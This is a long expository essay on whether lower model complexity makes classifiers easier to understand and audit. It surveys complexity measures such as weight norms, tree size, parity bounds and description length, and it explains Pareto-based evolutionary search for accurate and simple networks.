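# Does lower model complexity make a learned classifier easier to understand?

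## The argument from simplicity to oversight

A learned classifier is a function that a computer learns from labelled examples and that assigns each new input to a class. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, and a hospital might use one to sort tumours into benign and malignant. Some classifiers fit on one line, while others contain billions of adjustable numbers. It seems obvious that a person who has to vouch for a classifier is better off with one that fits on a line.

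Some optimisation research builds on that intuition with methods that minimise error and complexity together. They return a range of classifiers, from tiny and crude to large and accurate, rather than a single one trained only to minimise error. An overseer (anyone who must approve, reject or question a model, whether a user, an internal reviewer, an outside auditor or a regulator) could then look through the range instead of taking one model on trust.

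### Classifiers and their errors

*Pareto-Based Multiobjective Machine Learning* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2008) uses a standard data set of 699 breast tumour samples from Wisconsin. Each sample has a label, benign or malignant, and nine input features, which are the measured variables a classifier receives. Each feature, such as the uniformity of cell size, ranges from 0.1 to 1.0. A learning algorithm looks for a function that predicts the label from the nine features with few mistakes. The training error is the share of mistakes the function makes on the examples used for learning.

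A large enough classifier can achieve a low training error by memorising its examples and then do badly on new patients, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the test error on those. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 9,847 for training and the other 4,352 for testing. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that the error estimate will be too optimistic if the test examples play any part in training or tuning, and that an estimate from a single split can depend heavily on which examples are in each set.

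Three types of classifier matter most for the argument. The examples below refer to two of the nine scores, uniformity of cell size (x2) and bare nuclei (x6).

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input features, with a class at the end of each branch. The smallest useful tree has one test:

> If x2 ≤ 0.3, benign.
> Otherwise, malignant.

A linear model multiplies features by weights, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

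> If 14·x2 + 8.55·x6 ≤ 6.45, benign.
> Otherwise, malignant.

A neural network also forms weighted sums, but it passes each one through a nonlinear function before combining them. Each such unit is a neuron. Here the function is g(s) = s / (1 + |s|), which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

The classifier computes h1 = g(8·x2 + 3·x6 − 4) and h2 = g(5·x6 − 6·x2 − 1). It predicts benign if 0.6 − 0.5·h1 − 0.3·h2 ≥ 0.5 and malignant otherwise.

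Jin and Sendhoff extracted the one-test rule and the linear rule from very small trained networks; the weights in the network above are illustrative. For a sample with x2 = 0.2 and x6 = 0.6, the tree outputs benign. The linear sum is 7.93, so the linear model outputs malignant. In the network, h1 is −0.375 and h2 is about 0.44, which gives a score of 0.65 and an output of benign. A reader can check all three results by hand, but it is harder to say what h2 stands for, because it rises when bare nuclei score high relative to cell size, and that has no obvious name.

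### Why anyone gives up accuracy

The usual case for readable classifiers goes back to a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues describe. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor.)

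A less accurate rule-learning system, trained on the same data, learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A classifier that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have endangered them. A low test error would not have ruled out this danger, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

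The team chose logistic regression over the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned besides the asthma pattern. The asthma pattern itself was not really the reason, because there were several ways to repair it.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up, to one of the old data sets. Their model also included terms for some pairs of features, making 56 terms in all. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and it showed the asthma pattern at once. It also showed lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds a similar pattern for heart disease and believes that the old network had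 learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns as well. The rule system had not, so someone could have read every rule it produced without suspecting a problem with chest pain.

### Complexity, interpretability and auditability

People often run three properties together here, and the pneumonia project shows how they come apart.

Complexity is a property of the model alone, so one can measure it without involving a reader, for example by counting the nodes in a tree, the rules in a list, or the weights in a network. But the meaning of "simple" varies. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) applies the word to anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models. It suggests that the statistician Leo Breiman probably had only linear models and conventionally grown trees in mind when he reported that simpler models are less accurate.

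Interpretability is how well a particular reader can do a particular task with a particular model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. How much a person can understand depends on their time and expertise. A clinician at the bedside has moments to spare, while a scientist with a large data set may have days. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) notes that domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a smaller one. It also reports that some of the surveyed works used model size as a stand-in for the complexity of an explanation, and that none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand one.

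*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) offers a rival definition. It treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form and likens it to description length, roughly how much it takes to write the model down. That may suit physicists, but it makes the claim that simpler models are more interpretable close to true by definition, and an overseer still doesn't know whether a person will be able to understand the model. The claim is worth testing only if researchers measure simplicity and interpretability separately.

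For this argument, auditability means that an examiner can find a given fault. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it more broadly as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, which includes documentation, data records and access to logs. They hold that a system can be auditable in this sense without being transparent. Their example is an audit of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending and whose formula is a trade secret. Guidotti and colleagues recount how journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend received high-risk scores twice as often as white defendants who did not. So an audit can succeed on a model that nobody outside the company can read. Still, Verma and colleagues share the common view that complexity goes with opacity, and they treat that opacity as a serious barrier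 to auditing.

### Several senses of "interpretable"

Interpretability is not one thing either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates senses of the word that most papers leave mixed.

*Simulatability* is the strictest criterion. It requires that a person be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It can be measured by how accurately a reader who sees the model can work out what it will predict. Lipton points out that simulatability can refer to either the size of the model or the work per prediction, and that these can diverge. A tree ten levels deep may contain 1,023 tests, too many for anybody to take in whole, but any one patient passes through only ten, which almost anybody can follow.

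A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The small network above is simulatable but not decomposable, because h2 has no intuitive meaning. Linear models can also fall short, because each weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

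*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote. *Post-hoc explanations* are separate from these kinds of transparency. They are produced after training and may take the form of a sentence of justification, a heat map over an image, or a list of similar past cases. They can be useful without revealing how the model works, but they can also be plausible and wrong.

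The senses of interpretability do not rank models in the same order. Linear models beat deep networks on algorithmic transparency, but to match a network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered features, and then they lose decomposability. Size also matters. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The claim that trees are interpretable and networks are not therefore cannot be judged true or false without specifying the sense. The philosopher Tim Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, finds that models become interpretable in heterogeneous ways, but that one can state clearly what interpretability amounts to in each case.

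### The three premises

The argument from simplicity to oversight runs as follows:

1. Optimising error and complexity together finds the least complex classifier for each level of error.
2. Less complex classifiers are easier to understand.
3. An overseer who sees the whole range can audit better.

Jin and Sendhoff (2008) conclude that the method can "find the simplest structures that solve the problem best". They hold that in general "the lower the complexity, the easier it is to understand the model", and that having several good models will "provide additional knowledge that can help the user understand the problem".

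The middle claim has little support. Jin and Sendhoff cite their own earlier paper for it, and in their case studies they extract short rules from small networks but don't ask any reader to use them. Later writers are more careful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists brevity among the most common proxies for interpretability and adds that only evaluation with people can measure interpretability itself. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) describes sparsity, the practice of leaving most terms out of an equation, as a step toward interpretability, but says a sparse equation may still be uninterpretable.

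Premise 3 goes further than its sources. Jin and Sendhoff consider a user who wants to learn about a problem, while Karl and colleagues consider experts who choose a trade-off from the finished range of models. Neither case involves auditing, which requires finding faults in a model that someone else wants approved.

The premises can also fail separately. If the optimiser misses the smallest classifier at some level of error, the overseer sees needlessly large ones, but small classifiers may still be readable. If small classifiers are not readable, a range of them could still help an audit, because candidates that give different predictions for a patient, as the tree and the linear model did above, at least show where to look. The pneumonia team had something like a range by accident, and their crude model revealed one fault of the accurate one but missed others.

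### What would count as tracking

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that complexity tracks interpretability, and that claim needs a test it could fail. For a given group of readers, task and set of models, a complexity measure tracks interpretability if, for most pairs of models, the readers do the task better with the less complex one. This test uses only the order of the models, so a tree with half the nodes need not be twice as easy to understand.

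Any result then holds only for the readers and the task that produced it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list several tasks, including predicting a model's output, saying how an input would have to change to produce a different output, and spotting errors. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, the simplest network in Jin and Sendhoff's range ignores all nine features and returns the average label. Every reader could predict its output perfectly, but it would not help them find a larger network's errors. When a model is very accurate, a reader who knows the subject can also score well on prediction tasks by guessing the right answer, without understanding the model.

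Understanding also depends on the concepts readers already have. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Some algorithms that ran on large language models were predictable, while some that only counted terms were not. The participants saw only rankings, never the algorithms, so the study did not test simulatability in Lipton's sense. It does show that premise 2 does not hold for every reader and every task.

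The set of models being compared matters most. Within one family the comparison is at least well defined, since one can count the nodes of two trees, but different families share no unit of complexity. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored typical examples), and there is no established way to do so. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran sixteen supposedly interpretable methods on 216 data sets and sorted them by Lipton's senses, with trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability. They used sparsity and tree size as structural proxies but declined to rank the methods by interpretability, arguing that no consistent and objective comparison exists across such different model classes. An overseer choosing between a tree and a neural network needs that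 comparison. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once they have been validated, for instance in experiments with people, but also allow them when a method is immature or such experiments would be unethical. Showing that a size count is a good proxy for small trees does not show that it is one for networks.

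## What the complexity measures count

An optimiser needs a numerical measure of complexity to minimise it alongside error. Researchers use many such measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two models counts as simpler. The one-test tree, the linear rule and the two-neuron network for the breast tumour data show this. The sums below leave out thresholds and other constants.

| | One-test tree | Linear rule | Network |
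|---|---|---|---|
| Input features used | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nonzero weights | – | 2 | 6 |
| Sum of absolute weights | – | 22.55 | 22.8 |
| Sum of squared weights | – | 269.1 | 134.3 |

The linear rule has a third as many weights as the network, but its sum of squared weights is twice as large, so the network is the simpler model by that second measure.

### Weights

For a model with weights w₁, …, wₖ, the usual measures are:

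> Number of nonzero weights: ‖w‖₀ = how many of the wᵢ differ from 0
> Sum of absolute weights: ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₖ|
> Sum of squared weights: ‖w‖₂² = w₁² + … + wₖ²

Many learning algorithms minimise the error plus a penalty, which is usually a sum like these two multiplied by a constant. Karl and colleagues describe the penalty as a preference for simpler models.

A weight of 0.001 adds as much to the count as a weight of 1,000, and the count leaves out what each weight multiplies. The sums depend on scale. Dividing the linear rule through by ten gives 1.4·x2 + 0.855·x6 ≤ 0.645, which makes the same predictions, but the sum of squared weights falls from 269.1 to 2.69.

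In neural networks the problem goes deeper, because the scale can shift from one layer to another. Many networks use the function max(0, s), known as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Consider two tiny networks with one input and one neuron each:

> 3·max(0, 2x)
> 0.3·max(0, 20x)

Suppose one model has weights 3 and 2, and another has weights 0.3 and 20. Both output 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so they compute the same function. The sum of squared weights is 3² + 2² = 13 for the first and 0.3² + 20² = 400.09 for the second.

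Multiplying the weights going into any ReLU neuron by a positive factor and dividing the weights coming out by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that a network has one such free factor for every hidden neuron, so infinitely many weight settings represent the same function. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) shows that this rescaling can make the distance between two networks' weights grow without limit while their functions stay the same.

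The sum of squares is partly defensible as a measure if training penalises it, because training then also pushes the weights towards the values that express the function with the smallest sum. Here those values are two equal weights of √6, with a sum of squares of 12. The measure is therefore less arbitrary for a network trained until the penalty is as small as the function allows than for other networks.

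Counting the weights instead avoids the rescaling problem, but the count can still change when the function doesn't. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists other changes that leave a ReLU network's function intact, such as adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating the neuron in the first tiny network gives 1.5·max(0, 2x) + 1.5·max(0, 2x). This network computes the same function, but it is more complex by number of weights, which rises from 2 to 4, and simpler by sum of squared weights, which falls from 13 to 12.5.

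### Trees and rules

For decision trees, researchers count the tests (also called splits), the leaves where branches end, or all the nodes. The choice hardly matters, since a tree with s two-way tests has s + 1 leaves and 2s + 1 nodes. Depth, the number of tests on the longest branch, is a separate measure. Lipton's ten-level tree has 1,023 tests, but a tree with only 10 tests is just as deep if they all lie on one branch.

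Rules are often written as a list of conditions joined by OR. Each condition, called a term, is a set of simple tests, called literals, joined by AND. For example, "(x2 > 0.3 and x6 > 0.5) or x6 > 0.9" has two terms and three literals. Size can be measured by the number of terms, the length of the longest term or the total number of literals.

None of these counts depend on what the tests are about, so a test on a patient's age adds as much to the count as a test on an obscure laboratory ratio. They also depend on how someone happened to draw the tree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) describes two trees for the classifier "x1 and x2", one that tests x1 first and one that tests x2 first. The trees are the same size and make the same predictions when no values are missing. But if x1 is missing and x2 is 0, a reader following the first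 tree gets stuck, while a reader following the second gets an answer.

This is common in practice. The team collected all trees of depth three or less that scored within 0.02 of the best one, where the score was the error plus 0.01 per leaf. Data on whether people would accept a coupon gave 666 trees on average. Removing trees with a pointless last split, where both leaves give the same class, left 136 trees, which represented only 55 different classifiers. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, 12,785 trees reduced to 2,135 classifiers.

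McTavish and colleagues address this by translating each tree into a minimal OR-of-ANDs formula for each class and comparing the formulas. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, warns that the minimisation step can take exponential time and space on some trees, and that it can give wrong answers about equivalence unless the method respects two constraints. The time and space needed are not a serious worry for trees of depth three. The bigger limitation is that some simple functions look very complicated when written as an OR of ANDs.

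### A short question with a huge tree

Suppose a classifier receives ten bits and must decide whether the number of ones is odd. Computer scientists call this function parity, and anyone who can count can apply it.

Flipping any single bit changes the parity of ten bits, so every branch of a decision tree must test all ten, and the smallest possible tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Rule sets must also be large. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that an OR of ANDs for the parity of n bits needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, and that every term must mention all n bits. For ten bits, that is at least 512 terms and 5,120 literals.

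The measured size of parity falls sharply when the format changes. Wesonga also constructs formulas for parity with many levels of nested ANDs and ORs, and their size is at most 5n², or 500 for ten bits. *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2010) studies trees in which a single node can test whether the number of ones in some group of bits is odd, so one node is enough to compute parity. If we measure size by leaves, as *Lifting to Parity Decision Trees Via Stifling* (2022) does for both kinds of tree, the size falls from 1,024 in an ordinary decision tree to 2 in one of these.

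Most of the common complexity measures describe how a function is written rather than the function itself. The count of 1,024 leaves comes from writing parity as one-bit tests, and 400.09 comes from one way of writing a function that can also be written with a sum of 13. Always using the smallest version would only partly fix this, since "smallest" still depends on the format, and finding that version can take a great deal of computation.

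A node count can be a sensible guide to the work of tracing a particular model by hand. An overseer who receives a tree with 1,024 leaves has to read that tree, even if it has a one-sentence equivalent that nobody has found. But the count doesn't reliably show whether the model's behaviour is simple, and it's easy to confuse the two.

### Measuring the function itself

Some measures depend only on how a model's predictions respond to its inputs, not on the model's written form. The simplest is the number of input features the model uses. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) counts a feature as used if changing that feature alone changes the prediction for at least one input.

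In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) estimate the number of features a model uses. They take some examples from the data, replace the values of one feature and check whether any prediction changes. They tested this on decision trees for which they knew the true number. With 10 examples the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average, and with 500 it was always right.

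A feature count leaves out what the model does with the features, so Molnar and colleagues add two further measures. They split the prediction function into parts:

> f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + remainder

Here f₀ is the average prediction, and each fⱼ is a curve showing the average effect of feature j on its own (its main effect). The curve is computed by moving the feature in small steps, averaging the resulting changes in prediction over nearby examples, and adding up the averages. The remainder is everything that depends on combinations of features.

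*Interaction strength* is the share of the model's variation that the separate curves fail to capture:

> IAS = Σ (f(x) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − … − fₚ(xₚ))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

The sums run over the examples in the data. A model that merely adds up one curve per feature scores 0.

*Main-effect complexity* concerns the shape of the curves. The method approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they account for 95% of the curve's variance, and then counts the numbers needed to describe the segments. A straight line scores 1. The overall score is an average over the features, weighted towards those whose curves vary more.

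These measures give the same result for 3·max(0, 2x) and 0.3·max(0, 20x), which are the same function. They also allow comparisons between a forest and a linear model. But they can give a higher complexity score to a model that most people would find easier to read. On a data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a decision tree of depth two that used a single feature had a main-effect complexity of 3.0. A random forest, which averages many trees, used all eight features and scored 1.7. The tree scored higher because its curve has steps, which take more numbers to describe than a gentle slope does. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for a model's structure and can be large for short trees.

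Schneider and colleagues use counts rather than strengths, measuring the share of feature pairs that interact and the share of features with a non-monotone effect, where raising the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. They caution that a model that scores low on all their measures can still be complex and may not be interpretable in itself, though they expect it to be much easier to explain.

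Parity is still complex when we measure the function instead of its written form. It uses all ten features, all 45 pairs interact, and no feature has a monotone effect. If every input is equally likely, each bit has an average effect of zero, because flipping it raises the answer as often as it lowers it. These measures compare a function with a sum of separate curves, which here capture nothing, so the interaction strength is 1. Main-effect complexity is undefined because there are no main effects to average.

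### Description length

Description length looks like a way out, because a sentence is a description. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between models. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, one picks the theory that minimises the total of two lengths in bits: the length of the theory, and the length of the data when one describes it with the theory's help. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) applies this to classifiers as

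> L(R) + L(Y | X, R)

where R is a list of rules, X the inputs and Y the labels. L(R) is the complexity of the rules. The second term is small if the rules predict the labels well, so the formula contains its own trade-off between complexity and error.

Measuring length in bits requires a code. The ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data, but no procedure can compute it in general. *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) points out that in practice one has to define a class of models and a way to encode them.

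That choice determines the description length in the parity example. If the code describes decision trees of one-bit tests, the labels on the 1,024 leaves take 1,024 bits, not counting the tests. The sentence "Is the number of ones among ten bits odd?" has 41 characters, or 328 bits at eight bits per character. But a reader needs to know English and arithmetic to understand it, and the 328 bits don't include that knowledge. Description length is a good measure for a reader to the extent that the code matches what the reader already knows, and a code for rule lists isn't designed to do that.

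### Comparing trees with networks

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, propose a measure that covers both. They argue that sparsity, in the sense of few leaves or few nonzero coefficients, is only useful within one class of models. A linear model can't have more coefficients than there are features, for instance, while a tree keeps growing as its depth increases. Their alternative, *decision complexity*, is the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. They work it out as follows:

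| Model | Decision complexity |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Number of nodes, including leaves |
| Random forest | Number of nodes in all its trees |
| Linear model | Number of input features, plus a possible constant |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of similar past cases | Number of training examples |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which compares a new case with stored ones | Number of stored examples |
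| Neural network | Number of connections between nodes |

Jo and colleagues see this as an attempt to quantify part of simulatability, reasoning that a model that involves more decisions tends to be harder to simulate.

A single scale is useful, but there are reasons to doubt this one. The entry for trees doesn't fit the definition very well. A prediction from a full tree of depth ten uses ten tests and one leaf, yet the tree's decision complexity is 2,047. The measure also counts very different operations as one unit each, such as comparing one number with a threshold and measuring the distance between a patient and a stored patient across every feature. The one-test tumour tree scores 3, for its test and two leaves. The two-feature linear rule scores 2 or 3, depending on whether we count the threshold, even though the tree is clearly less work.

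Parity makes the trouble worse. If s is the number of ones among the ten bits, then

> max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … − 2·max(0, s − 9)

equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. A ReLU network can compute this with 30 connections: ten to add up the bits, ten to pass the sum to ten neurons, and ten to combine their outputs. The smallest tree has 2,047 nodes. Decision complexity therefore ranks the network as far simpler, and perhaps that's right, but a reader who saw only the 30 weights would have to work out that they implement "odd".

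Decision complexity can also conflict with the functional measures. When Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict white wine quality, the results included a support vector machine with an interaction strength of 0 and a main-effect complexity of 1. It behaved like a linear model, so eleven slopes would have summarised it. A count of its stored examples would reflect its machinery but not how simple its behaviour is.

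Billa and colleagues compare model sizes only within a family, counting nonzero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees. They declined to rank different families in their benchmark because judgements of comprehensibility are subjective. Two trees share a structure, so their node counts measure the same thing. They found that GOSDT, a method that searches for provably optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller trees than the standard step-by-step method. Accuracy was similar, though slightly higher for the standard trees.

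The counts can mislead even within a model family. One of the linear methods in the benchmark also used products and powers of the original features. It ended up with many more terms than ordinary linear regression, and Billa and colleagues add that each of these terms is also less transparent. The count misses this second difference, because a coefficient on age times blood pressure squared still counts as one coefficient. Billa and colleagues describe their counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, but they assumed this and did not test it.

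### Scoring the steps that lead to a model

The measures so far all apply to a finished model. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) starts instead from how people read a model. A person usually reads a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree from the top down. At each stage, the part read so far is itself a model, and some of these models make more sense than others.

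The first example uses two trees that classify 50 iris flowers from two species by petal length and width. Both trees have three tests and a depth of two, and both get two flowers wrong, so they tie on every standard count. But one tree seems easier to explain, because its first test already sorts most of the flowers correctly, while the other tree's first test leaves many errors for the later tests to correct.

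To capture the difference, they define a *step* as a small change, such as adding one test to a tree or changing one coefficient. A *path* is a series of steps from an empty model to the final one. If c₁, …, c_K are the errors of the models along a path with K steps, the path's score is

> γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … + γᴷ·c_K

where γ is a positive number that the user chooses. Lower is better, and a model's score is that of its best path.

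A companion paper, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019), has an example that is small enough to check. It predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with all quantities on a standardised scale. Here are three paths to that model, with the errors from the paper and the scores that follow from them:

| Path | Error after each step | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
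|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74, 0.25 | 2.43 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height raised to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 299 |

Starting with weight is a bad idea at every γ. Heavier children tend to be older, so a model with only the negative weight coefficient has a higher error than the empty model (2.04). Of the other two paths, the longer one is better when γ is 0.5 or 1, because its first step is already fairly accurate, and the shorter one is much better when γ is 10.

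As γ grows, the last term, γᴷ·c_K, eventually outweighs all the earlier terms, so a path with an extra step always ranks below a shorter one. In the limit, only the number of steps matters, with the final error as a tie-breaker. The fewest steps needed to reach a linear model is its number of nonzero coefficients, and for a tree it is the number of tests. These familiar measures of sparsity are therefore the extreme case in which it doesn't matter whether the intermediate models make sense. At the other extreme, as γ approaches zero, the first step matters most, then the second, and the best models are those you can build greedily by taking the largest available improvement at each step.

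The framework makes explicit an assumption that most complexity measures leave hidden. It also fits an observation in the companion paper that practitioners sometimes prefer deeper trees because they can explain and justify them more convincingly. But someone still has to choose γ and decide what counts as a step, and neither choice follows from the mathematics. The score also depends only on the errors along the path, so two paths with the same errors get the same score even if one introduces age and blood pressure and the other introduces two quantities the reader has never heard of.

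## How optimising error and complexity together produces a range of classifiers

Given a complexity measure, an optimiser can try to keep both error and complexity low. Usually no single classifier has both the lowest error and the lowest complexity, since a model with more parts can fit more patterns. *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical outcome as a set of solutions that shows the trade-off, rather than one optimal solution. Premise 1 holds if that set contains the least complex classifier for each level of error.

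### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose an optimiser has produced four classifiers:

| Model | Error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | 0.14 | 8 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 |
| D | 0.15 | 12 |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B and C each dominate D because they have lower error and lower complexity. No model dominates A, B or C. The *Pareto front* is the set of error and complexity values of all models that no other model dominates, so here it has three points. Someone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to choose D. Choosing among the other three requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for lower complexity.

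Most training methods build that judgement in from the start. *Scalarisation* adds the objectives into one weighted sum:

> error + λ · complexity

Here λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for each unit of complexity, and training returns only the model with the lowest sum. In the example, the sums are 0.20 + 2λ for A, 0.14 + 8λ for B and 0.05 + 10λ for C. B has a lower sum than A only if 6λ < 0.06, so λ must be below 0.01. B has a lower sum than C only if 2λ > 0.09, so λ must be above 0.045. No λ satisfies both conditions, so training never returns B. It returns C when λ is below 0.01875 and A when λ is above that.

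On a plot of error against complexity, the straight line from A to C passes through an error of 0.0875 at complexity 8. B has the same complexity but an error of 0.14, so it lies above the line, in a non-convex part of the front. Minimising a weighted sum of error and complexity never selects a point there.

B is the best model available if a reader can cope with no more than eight units of complexity. If every unit instead added the same amount of difficulty, there would be a good argument for accepting two more units to cut the error from 0.14 to 0.05. The first case is probably closer to how readers cope with complexity. An optimiser can find B by minimising error with complexity capped at eight, or by searching for the whole front.

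Jin and Sendhoff criticise scalarisation because a good λ is hard to choose in advance and a single solution gives the user little insight into the problem. They also note that it can miss solutions, though changing λ during the optimisation can partly fix this.

### How the algorithm evolves networks

Jin and Sendhoff search for the front with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of candidate networks and keeps the better ones. Each network has one hidden layer of at most ten neurons, which use the squashing function g from the two-neuron example. The error objective is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's output and a label coded as 0 or 1. The complexity objective is the number of connections, including the constants that neurons add to their sums.

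The algorithm stores each network as two matrices. A connection matrix records which connections exist, and a weight matrix records their strengths. For the two-neuron tumour network, the connection matrix would contain these rows, plus a row of zeros for each input:

| Signal to | from x2 | from x6 | from h1 | from h2 | from output | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
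| h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This network has nine connections. The weight matrix has 8, 3 and −4 in the places where the row for h1 has ones.

*Mutation* produces the offspring. It can insert or delete a neuron, add or remove a connection, or add random noise to the weights. Many evolutionary algorithms also combine parts of two parents, but this one doesn't.

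*Fine-tuning* then adjusts the weights of each offspring to reduce its error. It uses a version of the Rprop algorithm, which checks only whether the error slopes up or down with each weight, then moves the weight a step in the direction that lowers the error. The step grows while the slope keeps the same sign and shrinks when the sign flips, because a flip suggests that the last step jumped over a minimum. If the sign flips and the error has gone up, the algorithm undoes the last step.

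The algorithm writes the tuned weights back into the matrices so that the next generation inherits them, which is known as Lamarckian inheritance. The alternative is to let the tuning affect which networks survive without passing on the tuned weights. Jin, Sendhoff and Körner (2006) compared the two in *Simultaneous Generation of Accurate and Interpretable Neural Network Classifiers* and found that writing the weights back worked better.

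In the *ranking* step, the algorithm pools parents and offspring and gives rank 1 to the networks that no other network in the pool dominates. It sets these aside, gives rank 2 to the networks that no other remaining network dominates, and continues until every network has a rank. Among the four models above, A, B and C would get rank 1 and D would get rank 2.

*Crowding distance* measures how isolated a model is from others of the same rank. It is the sum of the gaps between the model's two neighbours on each objective. B's neighbours are A and C, so its distance is |0.20 − 0.05| + |2 − 10| = 8.15. Almost all of that comes from complexity, because the formula as printed doesn't rescale the objectives. Models at the ends of the front get a large distance, which makes them more likely to be kept.

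*Selection* draws two networks at random and keeps the one with the better rank. If the ranks are equal, it keeps the one with the larger crowding distance, so the population spreads out along the front. The cycle then starts again.

B survives in this scheme because the ranking never adds error and complexity together. But the search isn't guaranteed to find B. Jin and Sendhoff point out that the true front of a real problem is often unknown, and that people use the term loosely when they call the best models from such a search Pareto-optimal. Strictly, we know only that the search found no model that dominates them.

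### The networks it found

On the breast tumour data, a typical run ended with 41 networks on the Pareto front. The smallest, with three connections, returns the average label for every patient. The next two in size use one and two features, respectively, and Jin and Sendhoff turned each into a rule.

A network with one input and one hidden neuron computes

> output = w₃ · g(w₁·x + w₂) + w₄

Each of the network's four connections has one weight. Because g always rises, the output either always rises with x or always falls, so it crosses 0.5 at most once. The value of x where it crosses becomes the threshold in the rule. In a stricter version, Jin and Sendhoff assigned a class only when the output was at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and left the cases in between undecided. They did the same for the diabetes data, which describe 768 patients by eight features.

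| Network | Features | Mean squared error | Correct on all cases | Correct under the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, 4 connections | Cell size | 0.051 | 92.4% | 97.0% of 602 |
| Tumours, 5 connections | Cell size, bare nuclei | 0.029 | 96.4% | 97.2% of 680 |
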